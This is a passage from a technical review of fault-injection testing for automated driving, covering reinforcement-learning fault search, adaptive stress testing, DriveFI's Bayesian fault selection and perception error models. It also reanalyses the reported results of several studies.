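*R* = (10/*x*)² + 0.1*v* − *t*

where *x* is the gap in metres (capped at 200), *v* is the car's speed in metres per second and *t* is the time in seconds.

In a simplified drive, two cars travel at 20 metres per second, 45 metres apart, and the rear car's cruise control is set to that speed. The controller can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second squared and brake by at most 3, and it brakes once the gap falls to the safe distance of 20 metres. After two seconds, the agent freezes the rear car's measured speed at 15 metres per second. The controller accelerates to make up the apparent shortfall, but the reading never rises, so the car keeps accelerating. Five seconds later it is travelling at 30 metres per second and the gap is down to 20 metres. The radar still works, so the controller brakes as hard as it can, and the gap shrinks to about 3.3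 metres before the two speeds match.

| Time | True speed | Gap | Safe distance minus gap | Reward *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 20 m/s | 45 m | −25 m | 0.05 |
| 4 s | 24 m/s | 41 m | −21 m | −1.54 |
| 6 s | 28 m/s | 29 m | −9 m | −3.08 |
| 8 s | 27 m/s | 11.5 m | 8.5 m | −4.54 |
| 10 s | 21 m/s | 3.5 m | 16.5 m | 0.26 |

The five rewards total −8.9. The total is −19.8 in the golden run, where speed and gap never change, so the agent has an incentive to freeze the sensor again.

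The example also shows why the formula needs its speed term. At a gap of 45 metres, coming one metre closer adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while one extra metre per second adds 0.1. The speed term therefore guides the agent at first, and the distance term has more influence when the cars are close. When Moradi and colleagues left out the speed term, the agent found fewer critical faults. They included the time penalty to encourage early faults, but it can only do this if an accident ends the drive. If all drives last equally long, they all receive the same penalty.

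### How the agent learns

Moradi and colleagues trained their agent with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method that uses two neural networks. The actor takes the observed signals *s* and outputs a fault *a*. The critic estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected total reward from that point on if the agent injects *a* after observing *s*.

During a drive, the program adds some random noise to the actor's choices so that it tries new faults. It stores every step as a record of the situation, the fault, the reward *r* and the next situation *s′*. For training, it draws a random batch of these records and computes a target for each:

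*y* = *r* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*)

where *a′* is the fault that the actor would choose next and *γ* is the discount factor. The program adjusts the critic to make (*y* − *Q*(*s*, *a*))² smaller, then adjusts the actor so that its faults get higher estimates from the critic. The targets come from copies of both networks that change only slowly, because a critic that chases its own latest estimates can become unstable.

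In the example, the reward at four seconds is −1.54. Suppose the critic values the situation at six seconds at −7.32 and *γ* is 0.99. The target is then −1.54 + 0.99 × (−7.32), or about −8.8. If the critic predicted −12, training moves its prediction towards −8.8. Without the fault, the correct value from the same moment is about −19.4. Once the critic has learned both values, the actor shifts towards freezing the sensor, even though the reward at four seconds was negative.

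DDPG works with continuous fault values, whereas simpler methods such as Q-learning must compare a fixed list of actions. It can also treat the simulator as a black box, because the gradient used to improve the actor comes from the critic.

### Three ways to measure danger

Moradi, Van Acker and Denil compared three kinds of reward in *Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The simplest is derived directly from the specification. If the specification requires the gap to be at least the safe distance, the reward is the safe distance minus the gap, as in the fourth column of the table above.

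The second uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about signals over time. For cruise control, the rule is

always from 0 to 30 s: gap − safe distance ≥ 0

An ordinary logical formula is either true or false, which gives an agent little to learn from. Signal temporal logic also provides a robustness value, which measures how strongly a signal satisfies or violates the rule. For an "always" rule, this is the smallest margin during the run. It is +25 metres in the golden run above and −16.7 metres with the frozen sensor. The agent's reward is the negative of the robustness value.

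For this rule, the first two rewards use the same margin but treat time differently. Suppose one fault leaves the gap one metre too short for 20 seconds, and another leaves it 15 metres too short for one second. Summed over each second, the violations total 20 for the first fault and 15 for the second. The robustness values are −1 and −15, so the temporal-logic reward is much higher for the second.

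An engineer can also build the reward by hand, listing the relevant signals and giving each a sign and a weight of 1, 10 or 100. For cruise control, this gave −10 × gap + speed − time, with the factor of ten based on "practical experience". In the published peer review of *Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a reviewer asked how an engineer should choose these weights. The authors replied that the engineer can draw on knowledge of the system or run trial simulations to see how sensitive it is to each signal, though these trials add to the computing time of the search.

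### A frozen speed sensor

In 2020, Moradi and colleagues simulated a drive in which another car cuts in ahead of the test car and later returns to its own lane. The injected fault was a speed sensor stuck at a value the agent chose. In 100 simulations, the agent found 19 critical faults, compared with 3 for random injection. It found its first after 3 simulations, compared with 15 for random injection. The figures for random injection are averages of only two runs, and the paper shows a single training run of the agent.

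The agent found its 19 faults while it was still training, so the comparison rightly includes the training drives. The authors did not count the time spent repeatedly redesigning the agent and its reward, because it depends so much on the user's expertise.

The difference between 3 and 15 simulations is weak evidence. An agent has learned very little after two drives, and if 3% of random faults are critical, random injection has a 9% chance of finding one within three attempts. The difference between 19 and 3 is more convincing, but it depends on what counts as critical. Moradi and colleagues classified a drive as unsafe if its total reward exceeded that of the fault-free drive. Since the reward also rises with speed, a faster but still safe drive could meet this condition.

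As a second check, they took the most common fault value and start time from a high-reward drive and replayed the drive with that one fixed fault. In the replay they show, the gap was below the safe distance from 12 to 20 seconds. They do not state whether all 19 faults passed this check, or how many of the 19 were clearly different from one another.

### Five algorithms against random injection

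In the larger 2023 study, Moradi, Van Acker and Denil tested two MathWorks models, a cruise controller and an automatic emergency brake. The agent replaced the cruise controller's speed signal with a false value, and added noise to a signal in the emergency brake. They combined five actor-critic learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and A2C) with the three rewards, and trained each agent for 100 episodes, once with default settings and once after tuning (an automated search for better settings, such as the learning rate). A fault was catastrophic if it broke the safety rule, which for cruise control meant leaving too short a gap. Severity was the robustness value with its sign reversed.

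| Search | Cruise control: faults found (highest severity) | Emergency braking: faults found (highest severity) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, default settings | 10 (118.5) | 1 (1.34) |
| Random, about 70,000 drives | 0 | 0 |
| Agents, tuned settings | 10 (136.1) | 6 (1.34) |
| Random, about 450,000 drives | 1 (8.28) | 3 (1.92) |

The agents did much better than random injection in cruise control. In emergency braking, the fault counts were one and zero, which is hardly a difference. Random injection produced the most severe fault there, though the paper describes the gap in severity as negligible.

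The paper does not state what counts as one fault, but a fault is most likely one trained agent that broke the safety rule. With default settings, A2C found four faults in cruise control, although it was combined with only three rewards. Each experiment was run three times, giving nine trained agents per algorithm and 45 in all for each setting. On this reading, 10 of 45 agents broke the rule. The highest count for a single algorithm with a single reward, over both settings, is five, which is within the six this reading allows. The code and results are public as *Software and Simulation data* (2022), so other researchers could settle the question.

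If this reading is right, the table compares different units. It counts a successful agent once, however many of its training drives broke the rule, but counts every rule-breaking drive for random injection. However, ten successful agents may all have found the same fault. The totals show that training often succeeded, but not how many weaknesses the cruise controller has.

The random baseline was also weak. It drew a new fault value at every 0.1-second time step, so the false speed kept jumping. A car responds slowly, so these jumps largely cancel out. The average of 50 independent draws, which cover five seconds of driving, varies only a seventh as much as a single draw. This sampling almost never produces a reading that stays wrong in one direction for several seconds, like the frozen sensor in the example. In the 2020 study, random injection drew one value and one start time for the whole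 drive and found 3 critical faults in 100 simulations. The two studies used different models, so the rates are not directly comparable, but constant false values would have been a harder baseline for the agents to beat.

The authors matched the two methods by computing time rather than by number of drives, which is reasonable because learning takes time. With default settings, the agents needed about six hours per system, as did the 70,000 random drives. With tuning, the agents needed 115 hours for cruise control and 156 for emergency braking. The authors state that the 450,000 random drives took almost as long, but at the speed of the first 70,000 they would have taken only about 39 hours. Either the later drives ran more slowly or random injection got less time than the tuned agents.

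The severity figures for cruise control also need careful interpretation. Robustness is the gap minus the safe distance, and the paper puts the safe distance at 50 metres at most. A severity of 118.5 therefore means a gap of −68.5 metres or less, so the simulated car has driven through the one in front and is far ahead of it. The simulation evidently continued after the collision and the agent kept earning reward, so a severity of 136 is physically no worse than one of 118.

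For the fault space, the paper lists the permitted values of the false speed as −3 to 2. These are the limits it gives elsewhere for acceleration, but it gives the speed range as 0 to 30 metres per second. This may be a mistake in the table, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which range the agents used.

### Generating faults without a reward

Because rewards are hard to design, some of the same researchers tried a method that doesn't need one. *DELFASE* (Sedaghatbaf, Moradi and colleagues, 2022) uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. Normally, one network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial examples, such as pictures of faces, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator improves by making examples that the discriminator classifies as real.

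DELFASE trains the discriminator to recognize critical faults instead of real examples. In each round, the generator proposes 128 faults and the simulator tests them all. The discriminator then trains on 32 of these faults, labeled with their test results, and the generator learns to produce faults that the discriminator classes as critical. The passive version picks the 32 at random. The active version favors faults that the discriminator classifies with low confidence and that differ from those already stored. Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, DELFASE fixes each fault before the drive begins and cannot adapt it during the drive.

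Sedaghatbaf and colleagues injected faults into a cruise controller by adding an offset to its acceleration command. They varied the offset's size, start time and duration, each between 0 and 7. A fault was critical if the gap to the car ahead fell below four metres. Over 100 rounds, or 12,800 faults, 89% of the faults from active DELFASE were critical, compared with 81% for the passive version and 10% for random sampling. Active DELFASE was also slightly faster than random sampling (7.6 hours against 8.6), because the simulator stopped as soon as the gap became too short.

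These totals include the faults DELFASE tested during training. The passive version started slowly, finding no critical faults among the first 1,280 it tested, while random sampling had found 135 by that point.

The 89% that the paper calls "fault coverage" is precision, the share of injected faults that proved critical. It doesn't measure how much of the critical region DELFASE explored. In the last 40 rounds, all 5,120 faults from each version were critical. The generator had evidently found a region where every fault is critical, and further tests there add little. Finding where that region ends would be more useful, since an engineer could then set a limit on the acceleration command.

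Critical faults were also easy to find in this experiment. With only three settings, an engineer could use 12,800 simulations to map the whole space by testing every combination of 23 evenly spaced values of each. Simply choosing large, long offsets also works nearly as well as DELFASE. Of 100 faults with at least two settings above 7, 87 were critical, although these faults lay outside the permitted range. The authors chose 7 as the upper limit because larger values mostly caused failures.

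### The worst fault and the likeliest one

The agents in both Moradi studies look for the most damaging fault, however unlikely it is. Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. The agent controls disturbances *x*, which can be anything random in the environment, and a probability model *p*(*x* | *s*) gives the likelihood of each disturbance in situation *s*. The reward has three parts:

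- at every step before the end, log *p*(*x* | *s*), which is lower for unlikelier disturbances;
- at the end, a fixed bonus if a failure has occurred;
- at the end, a penalty equal to the distance by which the failure was missed if it has not.

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so an agent that maximises the sum of the logarithms also maximises the probability of the sequence. If the bonus is large enough, the agent first learns to cause a failure and then makes it as likely as possible. Lee and colleagues give the same bonus for every failure, from a light touch to a crash at full speed.

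Suppose errors in a distance sensor follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre. The logarithm of the probability of an error of *z* metres is then −*z*²/2, leaving out constants. A single error of 50 metres scores −1,250, while an error of three metres at each of ten steps scores −45 in total. If both cause a collision, adaptive stress testing ranks the second much higher. A search for the largest violation would choose the first if it led to a harder crash.

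The probability model therefore has to suit the kind of fault, and a model of ordinary sensor noise doesn't suit hardware faults. A flip in an exponent bit is about as likely as one in a fraction bit but can change the value far more, so a large error need not be rarer than a small one. Lee and colleagues also assume that disturbances at different times are independent. A stuck sensor breaks this assumption because it fails once and then stays wrong. Scoring each step separately would count this single fault as hundreds of independent disturbances, so the search would wrongly treat it as almost impossible.

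*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The agent controlled both the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors, so it could cause collisions through either. In the most likely collisions, the sensor noise was almost zero. The driving software ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road, and the agent could exploit this design flaw without disturbing the sensors. An engineer looking for dangerous sensor faults would have to fix such flaws first or restrict the pedestrians to normal behaviour.

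Koren and colleagues also compared deep reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, the method Lee and colleagues had used, which builds a tree of possible sequences and explores the promising branches. They report that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulation steps, which holds for two of their three scenarios. In the third, it needed 800,000 steps, compared with 1.85 million for tree search. The tree search figure is the average for one run multiplied by 100, to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in the result. An average single run found a collision after about 18,500 steps. Deep reinforcement learning found likelier collisions in all three scenarios.

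Lee and colleagues' differential version of the method searches for sequences that make a new system fail but not an older one. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. It would also suit tests of fault protection, where an engineer wants to find faults that make one design fail while another stays safe.

### Repeated faults, rewards and cost

Once an agent has found a fault that earns a high reward, it has little incentive to look for others. The faults it reports may also overlap. In the simplified drive, freezing the speed reading at 15 already makes the controller accelerate at its limit, so freezing it at 14, 13 or 12 produces exactly the same drive. A search could report these as four critical faults, although they all expose the same weakness.

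Moradi and colleagues stopped training their 2020 agent before it settled on a single answer, so that it would keep exploring. In 2023, Moradi, Van Acker and Denil acknowledged that each agent searches for one severe fault rather than many faults. To find more, they advised repeating the training, changing the settings or adding a penalty for known faults.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) tests two changes to the reward. Ordinary adaptive stress testing kept returning to one scene, in which a car stopped well before a crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it. The first change adds a bonus for failures whose paths differ from those already found, measured by the average distance between corresponding points. The second uses a formal set of driving rules to count a collision only if the car behaved improperly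 beforehand. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision among 1,000 sampled sequences. With the rule-based reward, it had behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the drive.

Such additions help, but each new term in the reward is another judgement that can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) replicated an earlier study in which reinforcement learning, combined with another search method, had outperformed random testing of a driving system. The tests varied the driving situation and involved no faults. When Giamattei and colleagues removed a confounding factor in how collisions were measured, the advantage over random testing disappeared. They suspected that the agent performed poorly because parts of the reward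 gave it contradictory or useless feedback and because its algorithm had to divide continuous quantities into coarse steps. They then extended the study to remove both problems. Their result does not show that reinforcement learning fails in general, but none of the three fault-injection studies described here, all co-authored by Moradi and Denil, has had a comparable independent replication.

Rewards also transfer poorly between systems. In the 2023 study, the hand-built reward accounted for 11 of the 20 successes in cruise control over both settings, the temporal-logic reward for six and the specification for three. In emergency braking, the temporal-logic reward did best, with three of seven. These counts are small, but they don't support using one reward for every system. The study warns that an agent trained on one system cannot be applied to another and recommends tuning for each new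 case. Engineers cannot tell in advance whether tuning will help. For cruise control, it took about 109 extra hours and produced no additional faults, while for emergency braking it took 150 extra hours and raised the number of faults found from one to six.

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that critical faults will be found. Training may not converge, and both Moradi studies state that an agent's failure to find a fault does not mean there is none. A reviewer of the 2023 paper objected that the method shifts the difficulty from finding faults to generating training data. Moradi and coauthors accepted the point and revised the introduction to address it. Their agent needs no data set prepared in advance, but it needs a simulator fast enough for thousands of drives and accurate enough for the faults to matter outside the simulation.

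### Later work, and what these agents corrupt

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) have since used reinforcement learning to find manoeuvres by one car that make others crash. They compare methods by the diversity of the failures they find as well as by their efficiency. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to maritime systems.

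*Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) is the closest to fault injection. In it, an agent sets the size of errors in what merging vehicles observe while those vehicles are still learning to drive. The paper argues that vehicles trained with purely random faults may learn to handle minor errors but remain vulnerable to critical ones. The vehicle that receives the false observation and the neighbour it concerns are still chosen at random, which stops the agent from attacking the same weak spot every time.

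Evidence from real vehicles is scarce. One exception is *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, which uses a feedback-guided fuzzer and follows its simulations with physical experiments on a car running Apollo.

The three fault-injection studies also don't change any weights or activations in a neural network. They corrupt a speed reading, a sensor signal or an acceleration command, all of which lie outside the perception system. The neural networks they describe search for faults, while the cruise controller in the 2020 study was a PID controller, a standard formula that corrects the difference between a measured and a desired value.

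A reviewer of the 2023 paper asked for more emphasis on sensors and perception. The authors answered that their technique could test such components, and they suggest treating a learned component as a black box and corrupting the signals at its boundary. For example, an agent could learn which false distances are dangerous, when and for how long. Engineers would then know what a perception network must never output. To find out whether a flipped weight could produce that output, they would have to inject faults into the network itself. Other researchers use reinforcement learning to choose which weight bits to flip.

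## Bayesian fault selection in complete driving systems

A reinforcement-learning agent learns which faults are dangerous by repeatedly causing them in a simulator. This is slow for a complete driving system, where one simulated drive can take nine minutes. DriveFI, a tool by Jha and colleagues, replaces most of the drives with predictions. It records a drive without faults, uses a statistical model to predict what each possible fault would have done at each moment, and then simulates only the faults predicted to be dangerous.

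### Safety potential

DriveFI measures danger by the safety potential,

δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop

The free distance *d*_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything. The stopping distance *d*_stop is how far it travels before stopping if it brakes at the highest comfortable rate and keeps its steering angle. DriveFI calculates both distances along the car's path and across it, and treats lane boundaries as obstacles. The car is in a safe state as long as δ is above zero in both directions.

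To find the stopping distance, DriveFI moves a simple model of the car forward in small time steps:

d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos *θ*, d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin *θ*, d*θ*/d*t* = (*v* tan *φ*)/*L*

Here *v* is the speed, *θ* the heading, *φ* the steering angle and *L* the distance between the front and rear wheels. The speed falls at a constant rate *a* until the car stops. On a straight road the result is *v*²/(2*a*).

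This measure is cautious in moving traffic because DriveFI takes the free distance to be the current distance to the nearest object, as if the car ahead could stop instantly. At 33.5 metres per second (about 120 km/h) and with braking at 5 metres per second squared, the safety potential is positive only if the gap exceeds 112 metres. A two-second gap at that speed is 67 metres, so the safety potential would be negative. A negative value therefore indicates a possible accident, and only a simulation can show whether one follows.

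### Predicting the effect of a fault

The prediction comes from a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link variables to the variables they influence. Each variable's probability distribution depends on its "parents", the variables whose arrows point to it. Jha and colleagues drew the arrows to match the flow of data through the driving software. The perceived positions of other vehicles influence the planner's raw commands, which influence the controller's smoothed commands, which in turn influence the car's speed and heading. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the diagram for successive moments and adds arrows from each moment to the next. DriveFI uses three copies, for frames *k* − 1, *k* and *k* + 1, at 7.5 frames per second.

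Every variable follows a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of its parents' values. The smoothed throttle, for example, might be 0.7 times the raw throttle plus 0.3 times the previous throttle, with random scatter. Training estimates the weights and the scatter from recorded drives. Some variables hardly change in normal driving, so drives without faults would not show what happens when they do. Jha and colleagues therefore added drives with random faults, injecting each kind of fault 20 to 50 times.

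If the throttle is at 0.6 in an ordinary drive, the road ahead is probably clear, because the planner would not otherwise have set it so high. But if an injected fault has set the throttle to 0.6, the value contains no information about the road. The do-operation, written do(throttle = 0.6), represents such a fault by fixing the throttle at 0.6 and deleting the arrows that lead into it. The value then has no effect on the network's estimates of the planner or the road. The arrows that lead out of the throttle remain, so the fault still changes the predicted speed. Variables that the fault cannot influence keep their values from the golden run. The result is a counterfactual prediction, an estimate of what would have happened at the same moment in the same drive if only the throttle had been different.

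The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Simulate the scenario without faults and record every variable at every frame.
2. For each frame and each fault on a list, apply the do-operation and calculate the most likely speed, heading and steering angle one frame later.
3. Calculate the new safety potential, and select the fault if δ was above zero in the golden run but is now zero or less.
4. Simulate each selected fault in a drive of its own, corrupting one output for one frame.

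The list contained 41 types of fault, each of which changes one module's output to a fixed value. A throttle or brake command goes to its maximum or minimum. A quantity without fixed limits, such as speed, doubles or halves, because the software might detect a larger jump as an error. An obstacle changes class or disappears. Each Apollo scenario had 2,400 frames, which gives 98,400 possible faults per scenario.

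### Two metres to spare

Jha and colleagues illustrate the method with a motorway scene in which all cars travel at 33.5 metres per second. Another driver changes lanes, and the test car's safety potential falls from 20 metres to 2. At that moment a fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car accelerates, the safety potential drops below zero, and even the hardest braking the model allows cannot prevent an accident.

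The paper gives no braking rate, but an assumed 5 metres per second squared shows why the timing of the fault matters. After the lane change, with 2 metres to spare, an extra 0.3 metres per second lengthens the stopping distance by the whole margin. Before it, with 20 metres to spare, that takes an extra 2.9 metres per second. If the fault adds 2 metres per second squared and the gap otherwise stays the same, a fault that starts after the lane change uses up the margin in 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for one that starts before it. At 7.5 frames per second, those times are about one frame and eleven frames. A random search would have to pick the throttle and also inject the fault in the right fraction of a second.

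### What the search found

Jha and colleagues ran the full procedure on Apollo in three urban scenarios. DriveFI selected 561 faults, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard when simulated. About 95% of these hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian, and the rest were lane departures. The median closest distance to an obstacle was 0.32 metres, compared with 11.19 metres in the fault-free runs.

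The hazards came from only 68 of the 7,200 frames. One scenario contributed none, because every other vehicle was in a different lane and a single corrupted frame could not push the car into another lane. In the other two scenarios, hazards arose when DriveFI made a pedestrian disappear or change class just as the software first registered the pedestrian, or made the car accelerate just as it began to brake. One of these scenarios also had dangerous bends, where the car had no vehicle to follow and a lost lane marking or a wrong steering value was enough to cause a hazard.

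The 460 hazards therefore reflect far fewer than 460 separate weaknesses. On average, almost seven hazardous faults share a frame, and neighbouring frames are only 0.13 seconds apart. An engineer would learn mainly about three situations, but that is still useful because random tests could then concentrate on them.

The selected faults were also unevenly spread across the software. The throttle command accounted for 24% of them, the input to the controller for 18% and the obstacle class after sensor fusion for 15%. DriveFI never selected 56% of the fault types. These included every corruption of the camera classifier's output, probably because the fusion step can use LiDAR data to correct a wrong class from the camera but cannot correct an error introduced after fusion.

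### Masking in complete driving systems

The random experiments by Jha and colleagues support the same conclusion. They report that in the processor-level tests on DriveAV, 0.02% of the faults led to a misclassified object, and none of these misclassifications changed the commands to the car. The percentage must be a share of something other than the 2,400 test drives, probably frames or objects, because 0.02% of 2,400 is less than one. A few misclassifications lasted several frames, at most eight, before new sensor data corrected them.

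Faults that lasted longer had larger effects. When random values corrupted randomly chosen module outputs for 10 to 100 frames in a row, Apollo's closest approach to an obstacle shrank only from 8.7 to 8.0 metres, but its largest distance from the lane centre rose from 0.34 to 0.70 metres, just short of the 0.80 metres that counted as a hazard. In DriveAV, the same kind of fault raised that distance from 0.024 to 0.43 metres.

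Jha and colleagues also ranked the module outputs by how often corrupting them brought the car closer to an obstacle, or further from the lane centre, than in any golden run. In Apollo this happened in 46% of the runs with a corrupted steering angle, 43% with a corrupted lane class, 10% with a corrupted obstacle class and 7% with a corrupted throttle. DriveAV tolerated wrong lane classes and missing obstacles much better. It has an extra neural network that detects drivable space, so it can avoid an obstacle that the object detector has lost.

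*VAP* reports a similar pattern for Autoware, an open-source driving system. It injected bit flips into the running software and measured how often an error in one program changed the system's final output. The share was 20.3% for the program that follows the planned path, 70.8% for the one that smooths the commands and 80.2% for the last one before the vehicle. Perception and localisation were more resilient. However, a changed output need not be dangerous, and these rates assume that a fault has already struck the program. The camera detector runs for 42 milliseconds per cycle, and each of the three later programs runs for less than 0.1 milliseconds. If faults strike in proportion to running time, the detector is hit more than 400 times as often as the last program. Even if only 1% of the detector's errors reached the final output, it would corrupt that output at least five times as often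 as the last program would.

Fusion is also limited when a sensor stays faulty for a long time. The genetic search in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* found safety violations in Apollo caused by faults such as raindrops on the camera lens or a LiDAR knocked out of position. More than 60% of the violations recurred in experiments with a real car.

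### The 3,690-fold speed-up

By the best-known figure from Jha and colleagues, DriveFI finds critical faults 3,690 times as fast as an exhaustive search. Simulating all 98,400 faults of one scenario at nine minutes each would take 14,760 hours, or 615 days. (Another passage in the paper gives 272 days.) DriveFI needed four hours, 1/3,690 of that time.

This compares an exhaustive search of one scenario with faults selected from three. It also leaves out the roughly 54 hours that Jha and colleagues spent simulating the selected faults, which they needed to find out that 460 were hazardous and 101 were not. It omits the training drives too. With 41 fault types and 20 to 50 injections each, there were at least 820 to 2,050 training drives, or 123 to 308 hours at nine minutes per drive.

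| What the comparison includes | Exhaustive search | DriveFI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure: one scenario, selection only | 14,760 h | 4 h | 3,690 |
| Three scenarios, selection and simulation | 44,280 h | 58 h | 763 |
| The same, with one set of training drives | 44,280 h | 181–366 h | 121–245 |

Even the middle row slightly overstates DriveFI's speedup. Its 561 simulations took 54 hours, or less than six minutes each, perhaps because some drives ended early in a collision. If each drive took the same time in DriveFI and the exhaustive search, the factor would be about 500. If the researchers repeated the training drives in every scenario, the factor in the last row falls to between 45 and 104. This is still a large time saving, but DriveFI may miss some of the hazardous faults on the list, all of which an exhaustive search would find.

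### Was random injection really so bad?

Jha and colleagues compare the 460 hazards with about 5,000 random experiments, which took several weeks and produced none. The two results come from different fault spaces. If 460 of the 295,200 faults on the three lists are hazardous, the rate is at least 0.16%, and 5,000 uniform draws from the lists should find about eight hazardous ones. The chance of finding none would be about 0.04%.

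So most of the random experiments must have drawn their faults from somewhere else. Almost half of them seem to be the 2,400 processor-level faults, which were bit flips in a different driving system on motorways. Other campaigns set outputs to random values instead of extreme ones. Jha and colleagues also injected the 41 listed fault types at random moments and saw no hazards from single-frame faults, but they don't report how many of these drives used Apollo. They would have needed about 1,900 Apollo drives for a 95% chance of at least one hazard. Some campaigns did produce hazards when a fault lasted for 10 to 100 frames, for example with Apollo's throttle at its maximum.

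A fairer measure of the search is its hit rate compared with that of uniform random draws from the same list. DriveFI's 82% is about 530 times the 0.16% that random selection would achieve if the 460 hazards DriveFI found were the only ones. If DriveFI missed as many as it found, random selection would succeed twice as often, and the factor would be 265.

Most of this advantage comes from choosing the right moment. The 68 dangerous frames allow 68 × 41 = 2,788 faults. An engineer who knew these frames in advance and picked fault types at random would cause a hazard at least 16.5% of the time, which is 106 times better than uniform sampling. Choosing the right fault type within the frame adds only another factor of five. A simple rule, such as injecting full throttle whenever the golden run's safety potential is low, might therefore have done nearly as well. Jha and colleagues did not test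 such a rule, although later work on weight faults used rules to choose the time of injection.

### What the model may miss

Jha and colleagues write that DriveFI helped them find all critical faults in every scene. This is true only of faults that the model predicted to be critical. They simulated the 561 selected faults but relied on the model's prediction for the other 294,639, so nobody knows how many of those are hazardous. Simulating a random sample of the rejected faults could have given a rough estimate. If DriveFI had missed half of the hazardous faults, a sample of about 1,900 would have had a 95% chance of revealing at least one. At nine minutes per simulated drive, this would have taken 12 days.

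DriveFI probably misses some critical faults, because its network can represent only straight-line relationships, while driving software is full of thresholds. Suppose a planner brakes at 3 metres per second squared when an obstacle is closer than 20 metres, and otherwise not at all. A fault that doubles a measured distance from 15 to 30 metres switches off the brakes. But a straight line fitted to distances spread evenly between 0 and 100 metres predicts a change of only 0.43 metres per second squared, so DriveFI might reject the fault as harmless. Classes fit a weighted sum even less well, since "pedestrian" and "vehicle" are not quantities. A sum of separate effects also cannot express that the effect of deleting an obstacle depends on whether it is in the way.

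The prediction covers only one frame ahead, so it would miss the effect of an error that the tracker stores for a second before the planner acts on it. The model also assumes that the current state and the observed variables determine what happens next, and that the same weights apply throughout the drive. It leaves out skidding, slopes and weather.

The scenarios left out some dangers. For example, no vehicle drove behind the test car, so a fault that caused hard braking could not lead to a rear-end collision. Even with a vehicle behind, the safety potential would not have reflected this danger, because it depends only on what lies in the car's own path.

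Selecting a harmless fault is a less serious error than rejecting a hazardous one, because only selected faults are simulated. Simulating the 101 selected faults that caused no hazard took some computing time, but it also showed that they were harmless.

### Missing objects and false objects

Since DriveFI, researchers have developed other ways to inject errors between perception and planning. Several use a perception error model, a program that imitates the mistakes of a real object detector. The simulator supplies the true positions of all objects, and the error model turns them into what the detector would probably have reported. This avoids testing the detector on simulated images, where it may fail differently than on real ones.

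Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, trained such a model on the mistakes the detector YOLOv3 made on real traffic photographs. The model estimates the chance that the detector finds a vehicle, given the vehicle's type, position, rotation and how much of it is hidden. In their scenario, one car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, and the front car brakes abruptly. A gap below 2 metres counted as a crash.

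Their search changes the probability of a missed detection. It runs 100 drives, picks the most dangerous ones and retrains a small network to make similar drives more likely, then repeats this ten times. The network learned to leave detection almost untouched at safe distances and to reduce it as the cars came close. In a final set of 100 drives, 52 ended in a crash, while 10,000 ordinary random drives produced none. The search had used about 1,100 drives by then.

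A much cruder method, which made the detector miss the car ahead half the time regardless of distance, caused even more crashes, with 77 of 100 drives ending in one. But these crashes involved long series of unlikely mistakes, many of them at moments when they made no difference. Comparing the methods by crash rate alone would therefore be misleading, because these crashes were on average about 10^69 times less likely than those from the adaptive search.

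Unlike DriveFI, this search records the probability of every choice it makes, so Innes and Ramamoorthy can reweight the results by importance sampling. They estimate a crash probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per drive, with a standard error almost as large. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each missed detection is independent of the last, given the object's position and the other listed features. Under this assumption, a 99% accurate detector that processes 20 images per second would miss a car for a whole second with a probability of 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. As in adaptive stress testing, a lasting fault breaks the assumption, so the estimate is of little use for assessing hardware faults. The model also cannot produce false objects, because it only simulates whether the detector reports objects that exist.

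*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network on recorded drives to imitate a detector's typical mistakes, including duplicate objects and errors that affect whole groups of parked cars. A list of hidden numbers controls which mistakes the network makes in a given scene. The search adjusts these numbers by following the gradient of the planned path's distance to other road users until the path leads to a collision. Each number may move at most one, two or three standard deviations from its usual value, which keeps the mistakes plausible.

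The planner in these tests had learned to drive by imitating humans. With the most likely mistakes of one detector, BEVFormer, the planned path led to a collision in 3.36% of scenes. The search raised this to 4.47% within one standard deviation and to 6.20% within three, which is 85% above the original rate. For the other two detectors, the largest increases were 65% and 75%. The mistakes behind these collisions were no larger than the detectors' real ones, so size alone does not explain why they were dangerous. Many of them made the planner brake or accelerate suddenly.

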